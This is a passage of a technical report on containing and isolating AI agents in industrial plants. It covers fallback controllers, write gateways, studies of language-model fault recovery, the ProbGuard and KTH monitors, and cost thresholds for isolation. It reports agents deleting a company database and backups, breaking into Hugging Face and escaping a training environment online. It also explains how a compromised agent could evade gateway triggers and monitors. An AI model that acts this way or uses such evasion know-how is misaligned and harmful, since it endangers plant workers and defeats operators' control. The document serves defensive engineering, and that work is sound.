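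A plant can't apply this rule in both directions, because it must always be able to remove a dangerous agent immediately. The fallback controller therefore has to make up for the growth under both controllers, so it should stay in charge for at least $2\ln c/\lambda$, or about 23 minutes, before the agent may return. Requiring an operator to approve the return usually has the same effect, provided the operator waits for the process to settle.

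Luo and colleagues switched controllers far less often, once a day, and excluded the two hours after each handover from their results so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. They also prevented chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. They chose these intervals to make the measurements fair and limit equipment cycling, and did not present them as proof of stability.

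### What remains unproven for language models

The calculation above depends on knowing how both controllers behave. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model supervises a conventional controller, and find that this knowledge is often missing. They describe a fast conventional controller that keeps the equipment stable while the language model changes that controller's parameters every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails or times out, the previous parameters stay in use. A watchdog would limit how long the controller can run on them.

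The parameters may be setpoints or the constants that engineers tune in a controller. In a simple linear loop, a new setpoint changes the target without affecting the loop's stability, but new constants create a different controller, with its own $c$ and $\lambda$. A language model that chooses these constants freely could switch the heater to an untested controller, for which no one could calculate a safe dwell time. Engineers can avoid this by letting the agent choose only from a short list of tested settings.

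Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance. They write its output as the ideal value $\theta^*$ plus an error $\delta$, and assume that large errors are rare:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is an upper limit on the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$. If the conventional controller can tolerate bounded disturbances, the process should stay within a range whose width depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions have to be justified separately for each system. Language models also lack the built-in limits and continuity that proofs for other learning controllers rely on, so a slightly different input could produce a very different output. Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of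 formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

The assumption about rare errors is even harder to defend if someone has compromised the agent, since an attacker can choose a large error every time. A write gateway can impose a limit that does not depend on the model. If it accepts only setpoints between 170 and 185 °C, and the ideal value is in that range, the setpoint can't be off by more than 15 °C. The agent could still do damage by moving the setpoint back and forth within the range, in time with the heater's natural swings, so the gateway also has to limit how fast and how often the setpoint changes.

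## Language-model agents for fault recovery in laboratory plants

When a pump fails or a cooling valve sticks, operators have to find a safe way to keep running or shut down. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London have tested whether language models can make such decisions. They published a framework in 2025 and, with colleagues in London and Hamburg, two further papers in 2026. The equipment was small or simulated, but the models could choose among pumps, valves and setpoints, which makes them more like a plant's AI agent than the specialised controllers at ENEOS Materials and Google. The experiments show a fair amount about what happens when a model proposes a bad action, but much less about what happens when the model becomes unavailable during one.

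### Two heaters and a 34-second reply

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, began with a planning exercise that involved no plant. They generated random maps of operating states, twenty for each of ten sizes, and prompted a model for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. Software checked each move on the route. If a move was not allowed, the model received a description of the error and was prompted again, up to five times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within that limit. A small LLaMA model found one for only 30% of the largest maps. The exercise tested whether models follow rules. It did not test whether a plant needs a model for this job, since an ordinary search algorithm could solve these maps without error.

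The second experiment used two small electric heaters on a laboratory bench, with a fan cooling one of them to imitate a fault. The model set the power of both heaters directly and tried to hold their average temperature at a target. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar, but in the simulation the model's error was almost three times the PID controller's.

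With the physical heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to reach an answer, and 73 seconds at worst. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running at the power it had last set, so its temperature readings were out of date by the time it answered. This led to more rejected proposals and even longer delays. The simulation paused the heaters while the model was working, which is impossible in a real process. *VoLo* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, makes the same point about physical agents in general, and adds that halting one safely may require an idling routine and not just a stop.

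Each delay was also a brief, accidental test of holding the last value. These tests are weak evidence about industrial plants because the researchers limited each heater to 0.3 watts.

If the model runs out of attempts, the framework is supposed to pass control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator. In the experiments, however, the software kept the last route or applied the best heater power proposed so far. The fallback was therefore not tested, and the checks could delay a bad command but not block it.

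### Eight faults in two simulated plants

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. The mixing unit has four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, and the agent switches pumps and valves on and off. In the reactor, PID loops control the temperature, liquid level and inflow, and the agent changes only their setpoints. The researchers compared two small models chosen for their speed and low cost, and ran each fault ten times with each model.

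| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: main pump fails | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: main pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: pipe clogs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fails | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: liquid leaks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: outlet pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
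| Reactor: cooling valve sticks nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Runs on the mixing unit took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Runs on the reactor took 52 and 43 seconds, respectively. The published success totals for the mixing unit, 60 of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, seem to include ten runs without a fault. Leaving those out lowers GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 85% to 82%.

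When the main pump weakened, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the bypass route needed but often started the weakened pump as well. Of its 184 activations for this fault, 71 were wrong. When a sensor failed, it sometimes chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. Neither model ever left out a pump or valve that the chosen state required. Unnecessary starts are comparatively easy to block because software can hold a list of the equipment allowed on each route. Vyas and colleagues suggest such a restriction.

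Ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The test was also easier than real fault recovery, because monitoring software identified the fault for the model. In a real plant, identifying the fault can be the hardest part of recovery.

### From detection to a new setpoint

The fouling fault in the reactor, in which deposits reduce cooling, shows how the system works.

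1. The temperature loop opens the cooling valve further to make up for the deposits. Eventually the valve reaches its limit, and the temperature keeps rising.
2. Monitoring software compares the readings with statistics from fault-free operation and reports the fault.
3. A planning agent looks up the permitted operating states in a database of plant knowledge and chooses one to aim for.
4. An action agent proposes setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. Here the successful proposal reduces the inflow, so that the reaction produces less heat.
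5. Software tries out the proposal on a simulation of the reactor with the same fault.
6. Further software checks the simulated result against interlocks, operating limits, the allowed recovery time and the speed at which the valves can move.

If the proposal passes, the software sends the new setpoints to the PID loops, and the reactor continues at lower output. If it fails, the software sends the reason back to the model and requests another proposal. After too many failures, a fallback takes over.

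Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the proposal and the check as

$$\hat{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t), \qquad z_t = V(x_t, \hat{a}_t, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{M})$$

The language model $\pi_\theta$ receives a prompt $p_t$, which includes the reasons for any earlier rejections, and proposes an action $\hat{a}_t$. The validator $V$ checks the action using the plant's state $x_t$, the stored plant knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ and a model of the plant $\mathcal{M}$. The action goes ahead only if the validator's result $z_t$ is "accept". Because the language model's output is partly random, the safety of the action depends on $V$.

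A validator can use rules, simulation or both. Rules can quickly show that a valve does not exist or that the plant can't move directly from one state to another. They miss a temperature setpoint that is within limits but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can catch this, but it takes longer and its accuracy depends on its model of the plant. The tutorial uses the same equations for its reactor and for the model that checks the proposal, so the check has no modelling error. A real plant would not match its model so well, and a simulation cannot test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled.

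### When the attempts run out

Vyas and colleagues allowed up to five repeat prompts in the reactor tests. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and repeat prompts rescued none of the other six. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 40% chance of success, at least one of five would have succeeded $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ of the time. They were not independent, because a model that gets a fault wrong tends to repeat the error. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time on the same fault, with about two repeat prompts on average, so repetition is useful when the model can use the rejection to correct its proposal. The tutorial recommends that the feedback state which limit the proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator. It also recommends stopping when the same kind of error keeps recurring, rather than after a fixed number of attempts.

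A plant also needs a time limit, because a fixed number of attempts can take too long:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + n\,t_{\text{attempt}} + t_{\text{fallback}} \le t_{\text{deadline}}$$

The invented reactor in the section on T2 needed its fallback controller within 3 minutes if isolation closed the cooling valve. Suppose a similar process takes 20 seconds to detect a fault, 35 seconds for each attempt and 10 seconds to start the fallback. With four attempts, the total is 170 seconds, which is within the deadline. A fifth attempt would bring it to 205 seconds, and by then the fallback might be unable to regain control.

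The reactor in the 2026 experiments had a fixed fallback policy for when the attempts ran out. The researchers counted runs that reached this point as failures because they wanted to measure the language model, not the fallback. They note that the plant may remain operational in such cases, but they don't report how the fallback performed.

They also report no test of cutting the agent off during an action. Such a test could have a different result, because handing over after a fifth rejection requires working software to count the rejections and start the fallback. If staff isolate the agent's whole runtime after the third attempt, the count may never reach five. A watchdog timer at the plant would still start the fallback.

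### Planning an action and carrying it out

In the tutorial's design, the model has no authority to carry out its own plans, but software applies any plan that passes the checks, without human approval. The system as a whole can therefore write to the equipment. If that software runs alongside the model in a cloud account, isolating the account cuts off both. If it runs at the plant, it can still complete an action that has already passed the checks after staff disconnect the model.

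The consequences of losing the agent also depend on what it controls. The simulated reactor's PID loops would keep regulating to the last setpoints, whereas the bench heaters would stay at their last power level. The mixing unit is harder to predict because its agents choose the equipment settings at each step. Without them, a pump could keep running after its tank had emptied, unless a level switch stopped it.

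The tutorial recommends monitoring slow actions, such as a gradual setpoint change, and comparing the live process with the simulated prediction. This monitoring also has to run outside the agent's runtime, or it will stop when the runtime stops, which is when it is needed.

### One valve open and one command missing

A valid plan can become dangerous halfway through. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to move 200 litres of solvent from a storage tank to a reactor through a small intermediate vessel. Valve 1 fills the vessel at 40 litres a minute, and valve 2 drains it into the reactor at the same rate. The agent plans to open valve 1, wait 10 seconds and open valve 2. A simulation of the whole sequence shows no overflow, so the validator correctly accepts the plan.

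The agent opens valve 1, and 5 seconds later a security analyst isolates the agent. The command for valve 2 never arrives. If the equipment holds its last commands, valve 1 stays open and valve 2 stays closed. The vessel has room for 120 litres, so it overflows 3 minutes after valve 1 opened. The plan and every command the agent sent were within limits, but the isolation prolonged a combination of valve positions that was supposed to last only 10 seconds.

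The validator could have found this by simulating an interruption after each command and letting the simulation run on without further commands. The result would have suggested opening valve 2 first. If the agent were then interrupted between the two commands, no solvent would flow. Engineers would still have to check that vapour could not escape from the reactor through the open valve.

### Finishing or reversing the transfer

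In a safer design, the agent sends a single request, "transfer 200 litres to the reactor", to a sequence controller in the plant's PLC. The PLC receives the whole request before any valve moves. It checks that the reactor has room, opens valve 2, confirms its position and then opens valve 1. After 200 litres have flowed, it closes valve 1, lets the vessel drain and closes valve 2. Staff can isolate the agent at any point without leaving the transfer half done.

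If the agent commands the valves individually, the PLC needs a recovery routine that can take over partway through. The routine would start when the agent's heartbeats stop and choose an action based on the state of the equipment.

| What the PLC finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reactor ready, amount known, operator approves | Opens valve 2 and finishes the transfer |
| Reactor not ready, return line available | Closes valve 1 and pumps the solvent back to storage |
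| Valve 2 fails to open | Closes valve 1, keeps the solvent in the vessel and calls an operator |
| Sensors disagree about the valve positions | Closes valve 1 and calls an operator |

With a 15-second watchdog, only about 10 litres would enter the vessel before the routine began. The PLC can close valve 1 immediately while it waits for the operator's approval. Approval matters if the agent may be compromised, because finishing the transfer could complete an attacker's plan. Finishing could also be dangerous if the agent had been controlling the reactor's cooling and nothing had taken over.

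The routine needs to read the valve positions and liquid level because the agent's log does not reliably show what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message does not prove that an action had no effect. A success message can be just as misleading. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of design software that reports saving a file although the dimension it was supposed to change is the same.

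According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), software can safely retry a step only if there is evidence that the step did not run, or if a repeat would be harmless. Sending "open valve 2" twice does no harm, but sending "add 50 litres" twice can double the dose. According to the paper, an action meant to undo an earlier one can also fail. For example, a pump meant to return solvent to its storage tank might not start, or the returned solvent might contaminate the tank.

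Few agent designs include a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people must be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary, which at a plant would probably include the operator.

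Engineers can also label each step according to when it is safe to interrupt. In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid robot that received new instructions while working. The labels allowed an interruption immediately, at the next safe point, or only after the step had finished. In 125 trials the robot always switched tasks at the correct moment, while the best of the other methods did so about half the time. The robot's software kept running, so the trials did not test the loss of the agent. At a plant, any step that must finish should run on the PLC, because someone isolating a compromised agent can't wait for it to reach a safe point.

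### AIR and recovery by the agent itself

In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent is responsible for dealing with its own accidents. Developers write plain-language rules, each of which names an action, an accident it could cause and what to do about it. After a matching action, the agent checks whether the accident has happened. If it has, the agent follows the rule's instructions, ends its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In one example, an agent pours coffee onto a television that is switched on, then has to turn the television off and clean up the liquid. *AIR* calls turning it off "containment", meaning containment of the damage, not the agent.

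In a test of AIR, a GPT-5 agent was given 250 risky household tasks, with hazards such as fire, electric shock and spills. It caused an accident in 143 and refused or failed to complete the rest. With AIR, the agent detected all 143 accidents and dealt successfully with 134 (94%), according to the paper's detailed results, though a separate comparison in the paper gives 92%. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks, but those tasks took 44% longer with AIR.

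The written instructions clearly helped. When the agent had to work out its own response, it succeeded in 81% of cases, and its average response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds. The researchers also ran the same 100 tasks three times, adding rules along the way to block repeated accidents, and the number of accidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks didn't change, this shows that the agent could avoid familiar accidents but is little evidence that it could avoid new ones.

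AIR does not help when staff isolate the agent. The agent checks for accidents and carries out the response, so disconnecting it removes both functions. A compromised agent could also skip them. The Singapore Consensus recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop for similar reasons. AIR could be useful for small mistakes while the agent is connected and working properly, with the fallback controller and SIS kept independent of the agent.

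### From household tasks to a plant

The household results suggest that an agent in a plant would recover more reliably by following written instructions than by improvising. This is plausible because plant operators also use written emergency procedures. The success rates cannot be applied to plants, however, because Xiao and colleagues judged whether the agent had restored a safe state but not whether it did so before a deadline. Checking and responding took about 31 seconds on average. In the invented transfer, another 20 litres would enter the vessel in that time. In the invented reactor without cooling, the temperature rose the last 10 degrees before the dangerous reaction in less than a minute.

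Many household accidents are also easier to put right than accidents in a plant. An agent can switch off a television and wipe up coffee, but it can't remove a chemical that has already reacted. When the researchers tested AIR on agents that write computer code, they did not score recovery for actions such as deleting sensitive files, because the agent could not reliably undo them. A plant should identify its irreversible steps and require checks before them, since recovery may be impossible afterwards.

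The simulated reactor is closer to a real plant because temperatures and flows respond to the agent's commands. Researchers could use it to get better evidence about isolation by cutting the agent off before it replies, between two commands, and during a slow setpoint change, while the process keeps running in real time. They would then record whether the fallback started and how close the process came to its limits. Both of the tutorial's simulated plants are available as open Python code, so other researchers could add these tests without building a plant.

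## KTH's automatic defender and the setting of isolation triggers

Staff who know how to isolate an agent still have to decide when to do it. If they wait for proof, the agent may do damage first, but if they react to every odd command, they will keep disturbing a process that was running well. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes software trained at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm to choose when to reset parts of an industrial network while an intruder moves through it. The intruder was a scripted attacker, not an AI agent, but the trade-off is similar because each reset can interrupt the plant.

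### Resets based on six packet counts

Software containers emulated the network's office computers, three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker started among the office computers and tried to break into a supervisory computer, learn from it how to command the PLCs, and tamper with a tank.

The defending software had to infer what the attacker was doing from six counts of data packets, which it received every 30 seconds. The counts covered traffic between parts of the network and to individual machines. Normal work also produces packets, so a high count could occur without an attack. Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods, or 14 days of traffic, to learn how each attack step changes the counts. Measuring how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million periods, so they measured only how it depends on the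 attacker's current action.

After each period, the software could do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset all of them together. A reset rebooted the machine, renewed its credentials and changed its network address, which removed the attacker's access.

The most successful version kept 500 guesses about the state of the network. It updated each guess using a model of how attacks develop, then favoured the guesses that best fitted the new packet counts. If 350 of the 500 guesses had the attacker inside a certain computer, the software estimated the probability at 70%. It had learned in simulation how to choose resets from these probabilities to keep the total penalty low. In each period, a tampered tank added 10 points to the penalty and a computer under the attacker's control added 1.5, or 3.5 once the attacker had learned from it how to command the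 PLCs. Resetting a computer added 2 points and resetting a tank's process added 3.

Le and Stadler compared this version with a simple threshold policy, two versions that used only the raw packet counts, and an idealised version that could see everything the attacker did. One of the three attackers went for the tanks as fast as possible, another explored the network first, and the last avoided machines the software had recently reset. On the emulated network, each learned version ran 20 times against each attacker, for 50 minutes each time. The version with 500 guesses had lower costs than the raw-count versions against all three attackers, and came close to the idealised one. In simulation, it also consistently beat the threshold policy.

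The threshold policy multiplies the probability of each state by its penalty and compares the total with a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. If the threshold equals the reset penalty, the policy resets a tank's process once the probability of tampering passes 30%, because the penalty is 10 points for tampering and 3 for a reset. But it leaves a computer alone even when a break-in is certain, because the penalty is 1.5 points for the break-in and 2 for a reset. The policy doesn't count the further 1.5 points that the break-in adds in every later period, which probably explains part of its poorer result. A plant that sets a threshold for isolating an agent should count all the damage that could follow from waiting.

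### The attacker model and the missing physics

The software's guesses depend on a model of the attacker's behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, the version that came closest to the idealised one had a description of its adversary. The guesses could be wrong if a real intruder behaved differently. Le and Stadler did not study how well their model works for other networks or attack types. Every run also included an attacker, so the results do not show how often the software would reset a healthy plant in a year without an attack.

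A compromised AI agent would probably be harder to detect from network traffic. The KTH attacker had to go through several stages, each of which produced traffic. An agent with write access can already command the equipment, and a harmful setpoint may take the same number of packets as a safe one. A plant therefore has to monitor the content of the agent's commands and the state of the process as well as the network.

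Le and Stadler did not test physical safety, which they list as future work. Their software does not receive water-level readings, and the penalty for resetting a tank's process is 3 points whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. In their model, a reset immediately returns the process to normal, but a real PLC could leave a valve open while it restarts. The study is good evidence that software can estimate an intruder's progress from limited data, but it does not support letting that software reset a PLC that controls a reactor.

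Help Net Security suggests that a plant could show its staff the estimated probabilities without using machine learning to choose the response. The staff would then need to know how high a probability justifies each step.

### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent will cause an incident if nobody acts. If staff act needlessly, the plant loses $C_F$, the cost of a false action. If they fail to act when they should have, it loses $C_M$, the cost of a missed incident. The expected loss is $(1-p)\,C_F$ from acting and $p\,C_M$ from waiting, so acting is better when

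$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose that a needless isolation costs \$200,000 in lost production and a missed incident costs \$2 million. Both figures are invented. Isolation then requires

$$p > \frac{200{,}000}{2{,}200{,}000} \approx 9.1\%$$

If switching the agent to advisory mode costs only \$2,000, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.1%, so staff can make the switch on very weak evidence.

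The formula assumes that isolation completely prevents the incident and costs nothing extra when it was necessary. If isolation costs \$200,000 whether or not it was necessary, the threshold rises slightly, to 10%. The formula also requires an actual probability, and a "risk score" of 0.09 on a monitoring screen may not be a probability.

It also compares each step only with doing nothing. Suppose advisory mode would prevent 80% of the expected damage, leaving \$400,000. Isolating the agent immediately saves that \$400,000 if the agent is bad and wastes an extra \$198,000 if it is not, so isolation is better than advisory mode only when the probability that the agent is bad is above 33%. If a compromised agent can get around advisory mode, so that it prevents nothing, the threshold drops back to about 9%. The plant's operators therefore need to know whether the write gateway blocks the agent's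 commands in advisory mode.

Preparation also lowers the threshold. If a tested fallback controller cuts the cost of a needless isolation to \$20,000, isolation is worthwhile when the chance that it is needed exceeds about 1%.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that the agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident on any given day, which is about one incident every three years. A detector catches 95% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. In 100,000 days there would be 100 incidents, of which the detector catches 95, and 99,900 normal days, on which it raises 999 false alarms. The probability that an alert is real is

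$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%$$

This is far above the 0.1% needed for advisory mode but just below the 9.1% needed for isolation. If staff isolated the agent at every alert, they would do so needlessly three or four times a year. This would cost about \$730,000 a year and prevent about \$690,000 in losses from incidents.

The assumed 95% detection rate may be optimistic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic says its automated monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour by its AI. In that test, half of the 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. The table shows how the result depends on the detector.

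| Detection rate | False alarms per normal day | Probability that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few incidents. Results from test networks can also be misleading because attacks are so common in them. In the emulation behind *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each time step. If incidents at the plant were that likely each day, about half of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

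### Limits that money cannot override

The formula treats a missed incident as a financial cost, which is unacceptable if someone could be hurt. Any sum of money assigned to an injury implies a probability below which the plant should keep running. People near the equipment would bear that risk while the company saved money. Estimates of $p$ are also least reliable for rare accidents, where an error of a few tenths of a percentage point could reverse the decision.

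A plant needs limits on injury that no saving can override. The KTH software has no such limit. It gives the process priority by setting a high penalty for a tampered tank, but enough savings on resets can still outweigh that penalty.

The injury limits also apply to isolation. Cutting off an agent is unsafe if it would leave a reactor without cooling, even when the agent is very likely compromised. Engineers should first rule out every option, including waiting, that could exceed an injury limit in the time available, then compare the costs of the rest. If no options remain, staff should shut down the equipment in the way that carries the lowest risk of injury.

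### ProbGuard and early warnings

A monitor that predicts trouble would leave more time for these decisions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe one that learns from recordings of an agent's past behaviour. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination of facts led to each other combination. From these counts it calculates the probability that the agent will stay out of any state that an expert has labelled unsafe:

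$$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,P_{\text{safe}}(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is a possible next one, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero for an unsafe state. Suppose 70% of past runs went from the present state to one with a 95% chance of staying safe, and 30% to one with a 50% chance. The present state's chance of staying safe is then $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 82\%$. ProbGuard intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold the user chooses.

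The researchers tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, on software that does not use a language model. The method gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The researchers also measured how often it flagged safe runs.

| Intervenes when the probability of staying safe is below | Average warning, by scenario | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
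| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that flagged every safe run, so an alert at that setting doesn't help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. The 30% setting is much more useful, although it gave less than a second's warning in three of the seven scenarios. It raised no false alarms in safe runs from six scenarios, but that test is too narrow to show that the false-alarm rate in a plant would stay below 1%.

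The other test used a GPT-4o-mini agent doing simulated household tasks. Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a 90% threshold, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. But a warning leaves the decision to the agent, so it offers little protection if the agent is compromised.

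The method is fast enough for most plants, as each check took about 0.1 seconds in the driving tests and less than 0.05 seconds in the household tests once ProbGuard had stored its calculations. But the researchers built each model from only 30 recorded runs, and even their weaker statistical guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests. The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. For a heater, "temperature above 180 °C" would not be enough without a second fact about whether the temperature is rising.

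Halting the agent can also be unsafe. If an agent has left the kitchen with the stove on, halting it leaves the stove on. A plant would need to estimate the probability of a physical hazard both if the agent stays connected and if it is isolated. It could learn the second probability by testing isolation on a simulator.

### Immediate disconnection and Bilfinger's warning

Some security specialists argue that there is no time for such comparisons. Michael Vallas, field CTO of the cybersecurity firm Goldilock Secure, wants software alerts to trigger immediate physical disconnection of critical assets. He cites an incident at PocketOS in which an AI agent deleted the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. He argues that by the time people have reviewed an alert and escalated it, the agent may have reached everything it can. His firm has a commercial interest in this argument,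 but his point about speed is sound.

In a personal blog post, *Agentic AI Without a Kill Switch Is a Safety Incident*, Khan applies the idea to OT and calls for a hardware-backed switch that works immediately and that the agent cannot alter. The switch must be independent of the agent, for the same reason that a robot's emergency stop must not pass through the agent. Immediate action is harder to justify as a general rule because Khan does not explain what would control the equipment once the switch has been used.

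Vallas's examples are mostly databases and backups, which stay as they are when disconnected, whereas a reactor keeps heating up. He accepts that a business should not turn off some functions unless waiting would be worse than an outage of an hour or a day. This is the same comparison as in the threshold formula, but without numbers.

Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, gives the main argument against automatic shutdown in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths*. If containment means halting production, an attacker can stop the plant by triggering containment, without damaging anything. He calls a security team whose only option is a shutdown a "free denial-of-service button". He wants containment to disrupt operations so little that nobody has to choose between safety, production and defence.

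His warning exposes a weakness in the false-alarm calculation, which treats false alarms as random. An attacker who can provoke one a week would cost the plant \$10.4 million a year if each led to a \$200,000 isolation, but only \$104,000 if each led to advisory mode. Staff should investigate a provoked alert because it shows that someone is interfering with the plant, though not that the agent is at fault or that isolating it would help.

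The two positions are easier to reconcile if automatic action is limited to steps that tests have shown to be safe and to cause little disruption. The gateway can refuse a command or impose advisory mode within a second. It can also cut the agent's link automatically if a fallback controller is ready. Disconnecting a whole production area should require either a person's decision or evidence that an outsider would find hard to fake, unless an injury limit leaves no time.

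### Sixteen minutes for an attack, thirty for a decision

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models got from the edge of an industrial network into its control zone in just over 16 minutes. The result is preliminary, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), and people had to approve risky steps. The test shows that a response plan cannot count on having hours, though a single run cannot establish how long attacks typically take. The KTH software would have had 32 chances to act in those 16 minutes. An attacker who instead takes over an agent that already has write access may not need to move through the network, which would leave the software no such movement to interrupt.

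After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

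The useful part of this rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause by default. Earlier, more depended on judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A time limit also does not guarantee a fast stop. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent that had reached the internet from a training environment ran for two and a half hours. This does not by itself prove that staff broke the rule, because the 30 minutes start only when OpenAI pages them. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

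Thirty minutes would be far too long for some plants. The invented reactor in the section on T2 needed its fallback controller within 3 to 8.3 minutes of isolation. A plant where the agent only schedules next week's maintenance could wait all day. Pausing is also simpler for OpenAI because pausing a training run does not cause anything to overheat. A plant can adopt the same default, but it has to base the deadline on its own process and have a fallback ready when the deadline passes.

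### Triggers for a fired heater

Suppose a heater is at 180 °C and could hurt people above 190 °C. Engineers have calculated that the worst commands the gateway would accept could heat it by 1 °C a minute, so it could reach the limit in 10 minutes. Handing over to the fallback controller takes 1 minute, and the heater may keep warming for another 3 minutes. Staff therefore have 6 minutes to check an alert.

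The calculation has to use the worst credible rate, not the current one. The hypothetical reactor with its cooling frozen would have used up its margin in an hour at its initial rate of warming, but it took only 11 minutes.

The thresholds that CISA recommends could look like the invented triggers below, which combine the agent's behaviour, the state of the process and the time left for checking.

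| Agent's behaviour | Process | Time for checking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command outside its limits | Steady | Over an hour | Gateway refuses and records the command |
| Five refused commands in 10 minutes, or signs of stolen credentials | Steady | Over an hour | Gateway imposes advisory mode and alerts an operator |
| Same, confirmed by an independent source | Steady, fallback ready | Over an hour | Fallback takes over, then staff isolate the agent |
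| Same, unconfirmed | Warming | 6 minutes | Gateway imposes advisory mode, and unless staff show that the alert is false in time, the fallback takes over and the gateway cuts the agent off |
| Any, even if it looks normal | Warming | None | Fallback takes over immediately and the gateway cuts the agent off |
| Any | At the trip limit | None | SIS trips the heater and the gateway blocks restart commands |

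To reduce false alarms from brief faults, the gateway might require a suspicious reading in three checks, 10 seconds apart, before it acts. This uses 20 seconds of the available time, and it does not help if a sensor is stuck, because the false reading will persist. An attacker could also space out bad commands to avoid the trigger, so the gateway should count them over days as well as minutes.

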